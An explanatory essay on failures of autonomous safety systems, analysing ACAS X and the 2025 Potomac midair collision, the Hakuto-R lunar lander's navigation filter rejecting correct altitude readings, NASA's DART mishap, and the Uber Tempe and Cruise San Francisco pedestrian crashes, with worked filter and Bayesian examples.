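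The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites later figures from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By these figures, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, improves safety by 20% and cuts alerts by 65%. The tests differ too much from those in 2012 to compare the results directly, but the developers may have given up some of the early safety gain to reduce alerts.

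Average results can hide a rare but serious fault, so *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to search simulations of ACAS X prototypes for the most likely ways they could fail.

All of this evidence comes from simulation. The FAA planned a first flight test for 2013, in which a prototype would meet other aircraft, some with TCAS and some without, in prearranged encounters. Such a test can show that the logic works on real equipment and that pilots accept its advice, but measuring the risk of collision would take more flights than anyone could afford. As of January 2026 there was no service record either, because no ACAS Xa system was in operation. RTCA, which writes the American standards, accepted ACAS X in 2018, but European regulators did not recognise ACAS Xa until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system that they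 couldn't certify in Europe.

### Shrinking the table and checking the result

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns, so it needs more variables and a larger table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives the table's size as over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft electronics. Researchers replaced it with 45 small neural networks that take up about 3 megabytes. Each network covers one previous advisory and one range of times until the aircraft lose separation. In the simulations of *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the original table.

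But a network approximates the table, and an error could send an aircraft towards the intruder. An engineer can look up any entry in a table, but a network gives an answer for every point in a continuous range, so no number of test points can cover them all. The 2020 paper notes that nobody had proved that a drone using the networks would avoid a collision from every starting position. One way to look for a proof is to take a region of starting positions, calculate every advisory the network could give there, and work out everywhere the two aircraft could then go. If no path leads to a near collision, the region is safe. The estimates have to be cautious, so they may fail to clear a region that is safe.

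*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses open-source imitations of ACAS X to study how to certify the neural networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead stores the table as a structure of yes-or-no tests and has its own method of verification. Even a complete proof would apply only to the modelled encounter. It would assume that the sensors had detected the other aircraft and that the pilots or autopilot had followed the advice within the limits of the model.

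### Why the method works here, and what it leaves out

Collision avoidance suits this approach unusually well because a few numbers describe the encounter, physics limits how fast they can change, and the worst outcome is easy to define. Unlike pedestrians near a self-driving car, most other aircraft also signal their presence, through transponders or through ADS-B, a system that broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position about once a second.

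Developers can also simulate many encounters cheaply. According to Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), an early American encounter model drew on 1,683 recorded encounters, while Lincoln Laboratory's drew on 427,367 from 134 radar sites. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) says ACAS X has been run through millions of simulated near misses.

ACAS X's narrow set of inputs leaves out much of what pilots and controllers know. Suppose a controller has cleared an aircraft to climb and level off 1,000 feet below another. Both crews may know this, but the collision-avoidance system receives only positions and speeds, which show one aircraft climbing quickly towards the other. ACAS X handles this case much better than TCAS does, but it still has no access to the clearance. It also can't detect whether the pilots have already seen the other aircraft and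 are keeping clear of it.

An aircraft with no working transponder and no ADS-B broadcast doesn't enter the belief state. This is another case of Dietterich's problem of the missing explanation, since improving the calculations won't reveal an aircraft that no sensor has reported. ACAS Xa can give a traffic advisory but can't order a manoeuvre if the other aircraft broadcasts by ADS-B but has no transponder, or if its transponder doesn't report altitude.

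### The collision near Washington in January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River while circling to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The collision happened about 278 feet above sea level and killed all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter's instructor pilot had twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it. The controller also told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words.

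The jet's TCAS detected the helicopter. Nineteen seconds before the collision, the crew heard the traffic advisory "Traffic, traffic", which didn't tell them where to look. Their airline trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they were busy with a demanding turn at night. They noticed the helicopter about one second before impact. They received no resolution advisory because TCAS II suppresses these below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending.

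Engineers set this limit because, in early versions, aircraft waiting on the ground set off nuisance resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Transponders can now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. TCAS worked as designed, and the crew still got no instruction. Better tracking alone wouldn't have changed that, because the limit applied however certain the danger was.

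ACAS Xa has the same limits. In simulations of the accident, it gave its traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS but still no resolution advisory. MIT Lincoln Laboratory then changed the altitude limits and measured the effect on the risk of a near midair collision, which it defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically:

| Simulated change | Reduction in risk |
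|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development, on the Black Hawk, with the jet's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

The report's summary describes the 90% as a reduction in the risk of a midair collision, but the simulation did not include the size of the aircraft, so it couldn't measure that risk directly. It also assumed that pilots always obeyed resolution advisories, responding to the first one after five seconds. The comparison of TCAS with and without the lower limit suggests that TCAS could have prevented many of these simulated near collisions if it had been allowed to issue advisories below that limit.

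Lower limits could bring back the nuisance alerts at a point when the crew has little attention to spare. In a simulator, investigators gave one crew a traffic advisory at about the same place on the approach. While the captain was looking for the traffic, the aircraft got too high, and he abandoned the landing. Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, presented pilots with scenarios using modified versions of ACAS Xa. All the pilots favoured lower limits, provided that nuisance alerts near the ground did not increase much. Their opinions are useful, but they don't show how many extra alerts there would be.

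The NTSB treats the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor. It puts first the FAA's decision to run a helicopter route close to a landing path, the failure to review that route, and the heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude over the eastern shoreline would have had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from a jet on a normal approach. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on the two routes past the airport came within 500 feet of aeroplanes 348 times. The FAA had the radar data but did not use them to track such encounters, as an organisation preoccupied with failure, in Weick and Sutcliffe's sense, would have done.

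The FAA closed that stretch of the route in March 2025 and restricted use of the runway during certain helicopter flights. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026), which can recommend changes but not order them, asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and to study lower alert limits and require them if they prove safe. It also asked for ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts and shows them to the pilots. In the NTSB's simulation, such a display would have first warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and shown them where to look.

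Congress has taken up the last request. On 7 December 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), negotiators agreed on a bill that requires ADS-B In and narrows the exemption that had let military aircraft fly near busy airports without broadcasting their position. The deadline for fitting the equipment is 31 December 2031, according to Corry's *USA lawmakers push ADS-B In collision-avoidance mandate toward 2031* (2026). Congress had not yet voted on the bill when the negotiators announced it. An ADS-B In display can show pilots where another aircraft is and which way it is heading, but it doesn't give instructions to climb or descend.

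## The Hakuto-R lunar lander that rejected a correct altitude reading

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, on 26 April 2023, Tokyo time, because the lander's software treated correct altitude readings from its laser rangefinder as a fault and ignored them. The lander carried out the last steps of a landing about 5 km above the Moon, then ran out of fuel and crashed.

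### The descent into Atlas crater

ispace (2023) published its analysis a month later. The lander began its descent about 100 km up and slowed as planned. On the way to its landing site it crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and the measured altitude rose sharply. The software compared this measurement with its own estimate, found a bigger gap than it allowed for, and classed the sensor as faulty. From then on it blocked the sensor's altitude data.

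When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was upright and sinking at less than 1 metre per second, as it should have been just before touchdown. By ispace's account it kept descending slowly, although people often say that it hovered. At that speed it would have needed well over an hour to reach the ground, but its fuel ran out first and it fell. On the Moon, a fall of 5 km lasts about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 130 metres per second. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that amateur radio observers who had monitored the lander's transmissions independently concluded that it had been in free fall.

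The cliff accounts for about 3 km of the 5 km error, and ispace's statement doesn't explain the rest. Drift is one plausible cause. Without altitude readings, a lander has to work out its height from measured accelerations, and small errors in those measurements add up.

ispace had included the rejection rule for a good reason, which was to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder broke. The software was a conventional state estimator that compared predictions with measurements, and it involved no deep learning.

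ispace puts much of the blame on a change of landing site after February 2021, when it completed the critical design review, the last major check of a design before construction. The original site was on the plains of Lacus Somniorum. Mehta reports that ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, told reporters the company chose Atlas crater only about a month before the December 2022 launch. According to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation*, ispace thought Atlas, which is more than 80 km wide, would be a more interesting destination. The company had simulated the landing many times with real terrain data, but the simulations did not adequately cover the ground along the new route.

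### Why one rejection leads to the next

A laser rangefinder measures the distance to the ground, which changes when the lander moves or when the ground beneath it rises or falls. A filter that assumes fairly level ground must treat a sudden increase of 3 km as a sensor fault, because the lander could not have climbed that far so quickly.

Navigation filters run much the same loop of prediction and update that Dietterich describes, but many test each reading before using it. Carpenter and D’Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, give the standard test. For a single measurement it comes down to this:

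m² = (y − ŷ)² / (P + R)

Here y is the reading and ŷ is the filter's prediction of it. P is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the prediction error, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. m is the gap between reading and prediction, measured in standard deviations. If m exceeds a set limit, the filter discards the reading.

The following numbers are illustrative, not ispace's. Suppose the standard deviation is 80 m for the filter's prediction and 60 m for the sensor noise. The combined standard deviation is √(80² + 60²) = 100 m. With a limit of five standard deviations, the filter discards any reading more than 500 m from its prediction. It predicts 8,000 m, but the ground has just dropped by 3,000 m, so the sensor reads 11,000 m. The gap is 30 standard deviations, so the filter discards the reading.

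A second later the lander has descended another 50 m. The filter predicts 7,950 m and the sensor reads 10,950 m. The gap is still 3,000 m, because a discarded reading can't correct the estimate, so the filter discards this reading and the next one too. When the estimate reaches zero, the lander is still 3,000 m up. If the filter had accepted the first reading, it would have given that reading a weight of P / (P + R), or 0.64, and raised its estimate by 1,920 m at once.

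A filter's uncertainty normally grows while it has no measurements, which widens the range of readings it accepts, but this may take too long. In the example, the filter would accept a gap of 3,000 m once the standard deviation of its prediction reached about 600 m. If the standard deviation grew by 1 m per second, the filter would reject correct readings for more than eight minutes. Carpenter and D'Souza warn of filters that start discarding measurements because their calculated uncertainty has become too small.

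ispace's wording leaves open whether the lander tested every new reading or shut the sensor out for good after the first failure. Mehta presumes that it kept rejecting them. In either case, the error protected itself from correction.

### A broken sensor or a wrong belief

A filter still has to reject false readings. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, part of the manual for a drone autopilot, shows the log of a flight in which outside interference, probably from a radio tower, caused false satellite positions.

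*Detection of outliers in navigation sensor measurements* sums up the difficulty of setting the limit.

According to this 2016 paper, if the limit is too low, the filter rejects good measurements and can get stuck in a wrong state. A limit that is too high lets bad measurements in. Most filters assume that errors follow a bell curve, under which an error of more than five standard deviations should occur about once in 1.7 million readings. Real sensors often produce large errors far more frequently.

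Even a perfectly chosen limit would show only that a reading is surprising, not whether the cause is a broken sensor or a wrong belief about the world. The size of the surprise doesn't show the cause either, since Dietterich's anomaly score would have been enormous in both cases.

The software has to apply Bayes' rule to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rangefinder breaks on one descent in 1,000 and that a broken one has a 1% chance of giving a reading within 100 m of 11,000 m. The probability of both is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. A working rangefinder above a 3,000 m drop would give such a reading about 90% of the time. On the plains, the chance of meeting an unmapped drop of that size might be one in a million, so the reading is about 11 times as likely to come from a broken rangefinder as from a drop. On the route into Atlas, the drop is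 certain, so the reading is about 90,000 times as likely to come from the drop as from a broken rangefinder.

The same reading and the same gap call for different conclusions in the two places. The rule made sense over Lacus Somniorum but became dangerous when ispace moved the landing site without changing the rule. As with Dietterich's blocked pipe, the possible explanations built into the software didn't include the true one.

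Later readings can help show whether the sensor has failed. If the rangefinder had stuck at 11,000 m, its reading would have stayed there while the lander descended. A reading that jumps once and then falls at the expected rate suggests a working sensor, although a sensor that had started adding 3,000 m to every measurement would produce the same pattern.

### Two failures with a bad sensor

NASA's DART spacecraft (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, unrelated to the later asteroid mission of that name) failed after its software relied too heavily on a sensor. In April 2005 it was approaching a satellite without help from the ground. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, when the software's estimate differed too much from its measurements, it discarded the estimate and started again from a GPS receiver whose velocity reading was wrong by about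 0.6 metres per second. A setting that engineers had changed late, without proper testing, then gave the new estimate too much weight for later measurements to correct it. The gap grew again, and the software reset itself about every three minutes. DART hit the satellite at 1.5 metres per second while its navigation system estimated that it was 130 m away and retreating. As with Hakuto-R, the simulations had left out the crucial condition, because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly.

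ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025, and this time the rangefinder was at fault. ispace (2025) found that it had delivered valid readings too late for the lander to brake. The last data came from 193 m up, with the lander moving at 42 metres per second, according to Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing*. The rangefinder was a new model on its first flight, because the supplier had stopped making the old one. ispace said that its software corrections from 2023 had worked, *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports. The crash confirms that the first lander's software guarded against a real danger, and that trusting the rangefinder more would not have been enough to make the landings safe.

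### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to make the filter less sure of itself each time it rejects a reading. In the illustrative example, the gap stays at 3,000 m and the limit at five standard deviations, but the filter now doubles the standard deviation of its prediction after every rejection:

| Reading | Standard deviation of prediction | Combined with sensor noise | Gap in standard deviations | Result |
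|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 m | 100 m | 30.0 | Rejected |
| Second | 160 m | 171 m | 17.6 | Rejected |
| Third | 320 m | 326 m | 9.2 | Rejected |
| Fourth | 640 m | 643 m | 4.7 | Accepted |

By the fourth reading, the filter's prediction is so uncertain that the filter closes 99% of the gap between the predicted and measured altitudes in one step. This would have saved a lander above Atlas. But if the sensor had been broken and reading 3,000 m too high, the filter would have accepted the false altitude just as quickly.

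Designers of drone autopilots face the same choice. The manual for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, describes a drone climbing a slope at a constant height above the ground. The filter may reject the rangefinder because its reading stays constant while the accelerometers show the drone rising. If the rangefinder is the active source of height data, the filter resets its height to match it after five seconds of disagreement. If other height sources are active, the filter marks the rangefinder as faulty and uses them instead. ArduPilot resets to the satellite position after about seven seconds. A reset can cause trouble even when the sensor is right. In a developer forum thread, *EKF mg hgt timeout*, a user suggests that the software registers the sudden change in height as a burst of speed, which the drone then moves to counteract.

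The PX4 drone autopilot lets the operator choose between two modes for handling satellite navigation. The default mode assumes that the signal is generally reliable. If someone switches on a faulty signal mid-flight, the drone resets to a false position, which the manual describes as potentially dangerous. The other mode assumes that the signal may be lost indefinitely and avoids resets while other navigation sources are available. If the drone's own estimate has drifted too far, this mode labels a correct signal as faulty, much as the Hakuto-R lander rejected a correct altitude reading above Atlas crater.

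A system can also postpone the choice by running several filters side by side, each assuming a different explanation. On the lander, one filter could have assumed a broken rangefinder and another a drop in the ground. When the first filter's altitude estimate reached zero, it would have predicted contact with the surface, while the second would have predicted several more kilometres of descent. Every further second without contact would have been evidence against a broken rangefinder. PX4 can run up to 16 filters, each using a different combination of motion sensors and compasses, and select the most consistent one. The filters take computing power, and in the developers' tests on one common type of processor, four ran acceptably. The method also works only if an engineer has thought of the right explanation in advance, and the craft still has to act on one of the estimates while it waits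 for evidence.

The craft can sometimes get that evidence by moving. Suppose the rangefinder reads 4,000 m and the filter's estimate is 1,000 m. Tilting the beam by 20 degrees makes its path to level ground 6.4% longer. If the ground is 4,000 m away, the reading should rise by about 257 m. If the sensor is adding 3,000 m to a true distance of 1,000 m, it should rise by only 64 m. The test uses fuel and time, and if the whole lander has to tilt, its engine also pushes it sideways. Sloping ground could also make the result misleading.

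PX4 uses movement in a similar way to check whether something is blocking the rangefinder. It compares the drone's vertical speed with the rate at which the measured distance changes. After a failed check, it accepts the rangefinder's readings again only if the two agree for at least a second while the drone is climbing or descending at 0.5 metres per second or more. But it runs this check only when the drone isn't moving horizontally, because the check depends on the ground height staying the same, so a craft flying over a crater rim could not use it.

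Independent sensors are the most direct remedy, provided that they don't rely on the same data as the system they check. DART's collision-avoidance system used the same navigation data as its guidance system, so it had the same error. NASA recommended that similar spacecraft in the future have a collision-avoidance sensor completely separate from their main navigation sensors. Payload reports that neither of ispace's landers carried a visual sensor for measuring its distance from the surface. After the second crash, ispace estimated that choosing new landing sensors and expanding its tests would add as much as 1.5 billion yen (about $10 million) to the cost of its next two missions.

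Outside experts who reviewed that crash recommended terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander compares its view of the ground with a stored map. They also recommended more testing and better methods of detecting and isolating faults, according to ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026). A map of Atlas would have explained the altitude reading that the first lander rejected, but a map can also be wrong, and matching it to the ground requires a usable view of the surface. ispace plans to install terrain-relative navigation on future missions. Its next lander, ULTRA, passed its preliminary design review in November 2026 and is due to launch in 2028, according to sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026).

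## Two pedestrian collisions with self-driving cars, Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 after its software kept discarding information it had already gathered about her. This was nearly the opposite of the fault in the Hakuto-R lander, whose software kept a wrong estimate and rejected the readings that would have corrected it. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on with her underneath. These crashes are poor evidence of how well robotaxis drive today, but investigators could read in the logs much of what each system had estimated from moment to moment, which nobody can do with a human driver.

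### What Uber's software predicted

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of North Mill Avenue, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (70 km/h), with a safety driver at the wheel. The woman was walking from the car's left to its right when it hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

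The car had eight radars, a set of cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car recorded no sensor failures. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first label in the timeline came from the radar and all later labels came from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
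|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car's own |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Standing still after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
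| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian and never predicted that she would walk across the road. It worked out an object's path in three steps:

1. Label the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. Give it the usual goal for that label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally follow the lane.
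3. Combine the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it, and generate possible paths.

The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its history and treated it as new. This explains the pattern in the table. At 4.2 seconds the software relabelled the woman as a "vehicle", and without any history it had no direction of travel for her. The label then lasted long enough for the software to gather a little history, and it predicted that the vehicle would drive along the left lane. When the label changed again, it ignored that history too.

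Uber's engineers had designed the software to discard an object's past positions whenever its label changed. This made the predicted path depend on the label, which was the least reliable information the software had. A person pushing a bicycle, for example, doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. The design had a plausible rationale, since a new label can mean that the tracker has switched to a different object, and the old positions would then give a false direction.

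In the belief state Dietterich describes, doubt about what an object is doesn't have to affect the record of where it has been. The system could have assigned a 40% probability to "bicycle", 30% to "vehicle" and 30% to something else, while keeping the same past positions under all three.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's measurements shows that those positions were enough to predict the collision, however the software classified the woman. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she was just entering the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the kerb, so she had walked about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds. If she continued in a straight line at that pace, she would cover about another 23 feet before the car arrived, which would put her about 43 feet from the kerb. The car's lane extended from about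 33 to 47 feet, so she would be in front of the car.

### A pedestrian where the software expected none

The software's second weakness was that it assigned the goal of crossing the road only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed if it continuously labelled that person a pedestrian, but it had not recognised the victim as one.

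People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks. The safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for them. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The median had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated and managed the risk. In terms of Weick and Sutcliffe's five practices, Uber had plenty of uneventful encounters to learn from, but it applied the lesson to driver training and not to the software.

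In the Tempe collision, perception was the most successful of Endsley's three levels. The sensors located the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system kept detecting her until impact. Comprehension failed because the software never identified her as a person crossing the road. Projection also failed, and this led directly to the collision. A correct prediction of her path could have triggered braking even if the software had mislabeled her.

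The wrong projection also produced a bad plan. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software estimated that an unknown object was standing still, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it on the right, but the woman was walking in that direction. Three-tenths of a second later she was blocking that path, and the software classified the situation as an emergency for the first time.

### The one-second delay

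Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over during that second. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and said it was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres caused by false alarms. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began.

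If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's worry about needless braking was reasonable. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these 25 followed a false alarm. Still, the policy depended on the driver noticing an emergency without a warning.

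The delay probably did less harm than its notoriety suggests. When it began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 73 feet from the point of impact. If the car had started braking then, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph because of the limit on how quickly braking could increase. Uber later made that limit four times as high, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Immediate full braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced it to about 17 mph, ignoring any lag in the brakes.

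The car had lost far more time before the emergency began. It was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 140 feet without exceeding either limit. Emergency braking did not become necessary until a little over two seconds before impact.

Volvo had built its own collision warning and automatic braking into the car, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

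### The safety driver and her employer

According to the NTSB, the safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up again about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet's data contradicted this. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

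The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the Tempe collision was the safety operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

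The Uber division that ran the tests had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings. About five months before the Tempe crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

Whether the driver belongs at the top of the list of causes is debatable. She chose to watch television when she could have looked up at the road. But people are poor monitors of automation that seldom fails, as the NTSB acknowledges, and she had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Uber relied entirely on her to guard against a known weakness in its software, even though people were known to be bad at this kind of monitoring.

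Uber changed the software before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's history when the object's label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some of these changes before the crash. Uber also ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from Tempe. That version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. Because it also labelled her correctly, the test doesn't show how much keeping the object's history would have helped on its own.

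### How the pedestrian in San Francisco came to be under the car

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on the approach to Market Street. Cruise (2024) later released a technical analysis of what followed by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired, with many passages blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined that analysis with a law firm's report on the company's conduct to produce a single timeline and a more critical reading of the same facts.

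After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and later fled. The Nissan carried her for 1.7 seconds, first on its bonnet and then on its roof, before she fell into the robotaxi's lane.

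The robotaxi had detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her, and it labelled and tracked her correctly until the Nissan struck her. It had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. A human driver who sees a car about to hit someone in the next lane can anticipate that the collision may affect their own lane, but the software checked only whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the robotaxi's path. According to Exponent, it did not account for the possibility that they might collide with each other. At the moment they did, it was predicting that neither would enter its path.

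Within a second of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the robotaxi's software began to lose track of her. It last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi braked for an unidentified object in the road ahead only a quarter of a second before contact, slowing from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. The front bumper hit her, and 0.23 seconds later the left front wheel ran over her.

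The sources disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided the collision. Exponent writes that it might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact 2.9 seconds earlier. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough. The woman landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had no time to spare if it had waited until then, but more than two seconds if it had begun braking at the first collision.

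Exponent adds that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman points out that the industry promises better sensors and faster reactions than people have, and that the robotaxi didn't brake particularly quickly for a computer.

### Why the robotaxi took the impact for a side collision

The robotaxi detected at once that it had hit something. Its collision software inferred the point of impact from the position of the nearest tracked object just before contact. This method was sensible as long as the tracking was accurate, but the woman was lying close to the front of the car, and the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. The lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The track therefore put her beside the car, and the software recorded a side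 collision.

The software treated a side collision as less serious than a frontal one. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After this one, the software selected an "outermost lane stop", a maneuver that pulls the car out of traffic to the edge of the road.

This still shouldn't have made the car move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabeled on the software's map, so the software did not classify the spot as a proper stopping point. The robotaxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then drove on, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging the woman about 20 feet.

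Exponent names the root cause of this movement as the system mistaking the impact for a side collision, with the map error as a contributing factor. The software's difficulty in recognising her as a pedestrian did not contribute, because after a collision the system treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person. To keep the car still, the system needed to determine where she was relative to the car.

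### The data that showed where she was

The robotaxi recorded several signs that someone was underneath it:

- A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't label or track them.
- The anti-lock brakes activated 0.23 seconds after contact, as the left front wheel went over her.
- The traction control, which limits wheelspin, activated at 3.8 seconds because her body was resisting the car's movement.
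- By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels.

The last of these stopped the car. Software that monitored the robotaxi for malfunctions mistook the mismatch for a fault and put the car into a restricted mode, in which it slowed and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without this response, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

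The system had tracked a woman for half a minute, another car had hit her a few feet from the self-driving car, and less than five seconds later the system was no longer tracking her. It should also have treated her disappearance as evidence that she was somewhere its sensors couldn't see.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the robotaxi first stopped there was a 10% chance that the pedestrian was under it and a 90% chance that she was lying somewhere in view. The sensors would miss her 2% of the time if she was in view and 90% of the time if she was under the car. The probability that she was in view and missed is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the probability that she was under the car and missed is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the sensors find nobody, there is an 83% chance that she is under the car. The software can make this calculation only if it continues to represent her as part of the scene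 after the sensors stop detecting her.

Nobody could correct the car in time. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval to move, because it had information that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving further.

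Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not mention it in their first meetings with state and federal regulators. They relied instead on a video, which connection problems sometimes kept officials from seeing properly. On 24 October 2023, California suspended the company's permit to operate driverless cars.

Two weeks later Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes the company as saying that a car could try to pull over when it should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

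### Two ways of losing a pedestrian

Both systems lost track of a person they had already detected, but at different points and with different results. In Tempe, the sensor data were good until the collision. Each time the software relabeled the woman, it discarded her tracking history, leaving a series of separate snapshots in which nothing was heading for the car. Keeping that history would have solved much of the problem without a new sensor.

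The same repair would not have been enough in San Francisco. The robotaxi needed to update its estimate of its own condition after an event its designers had not planned for. The car was now damaged and had a person beneath it, and signals from its brakes and wheels reflected the change. But the wheel-monitoring software was designed to detect mechanical faults, and the collision software relied on tracking from before the impact. If the system's belief state had included the car's own condition, "someone is under the car" could have been one of the possible states, and each of these signals would have raised its probability.

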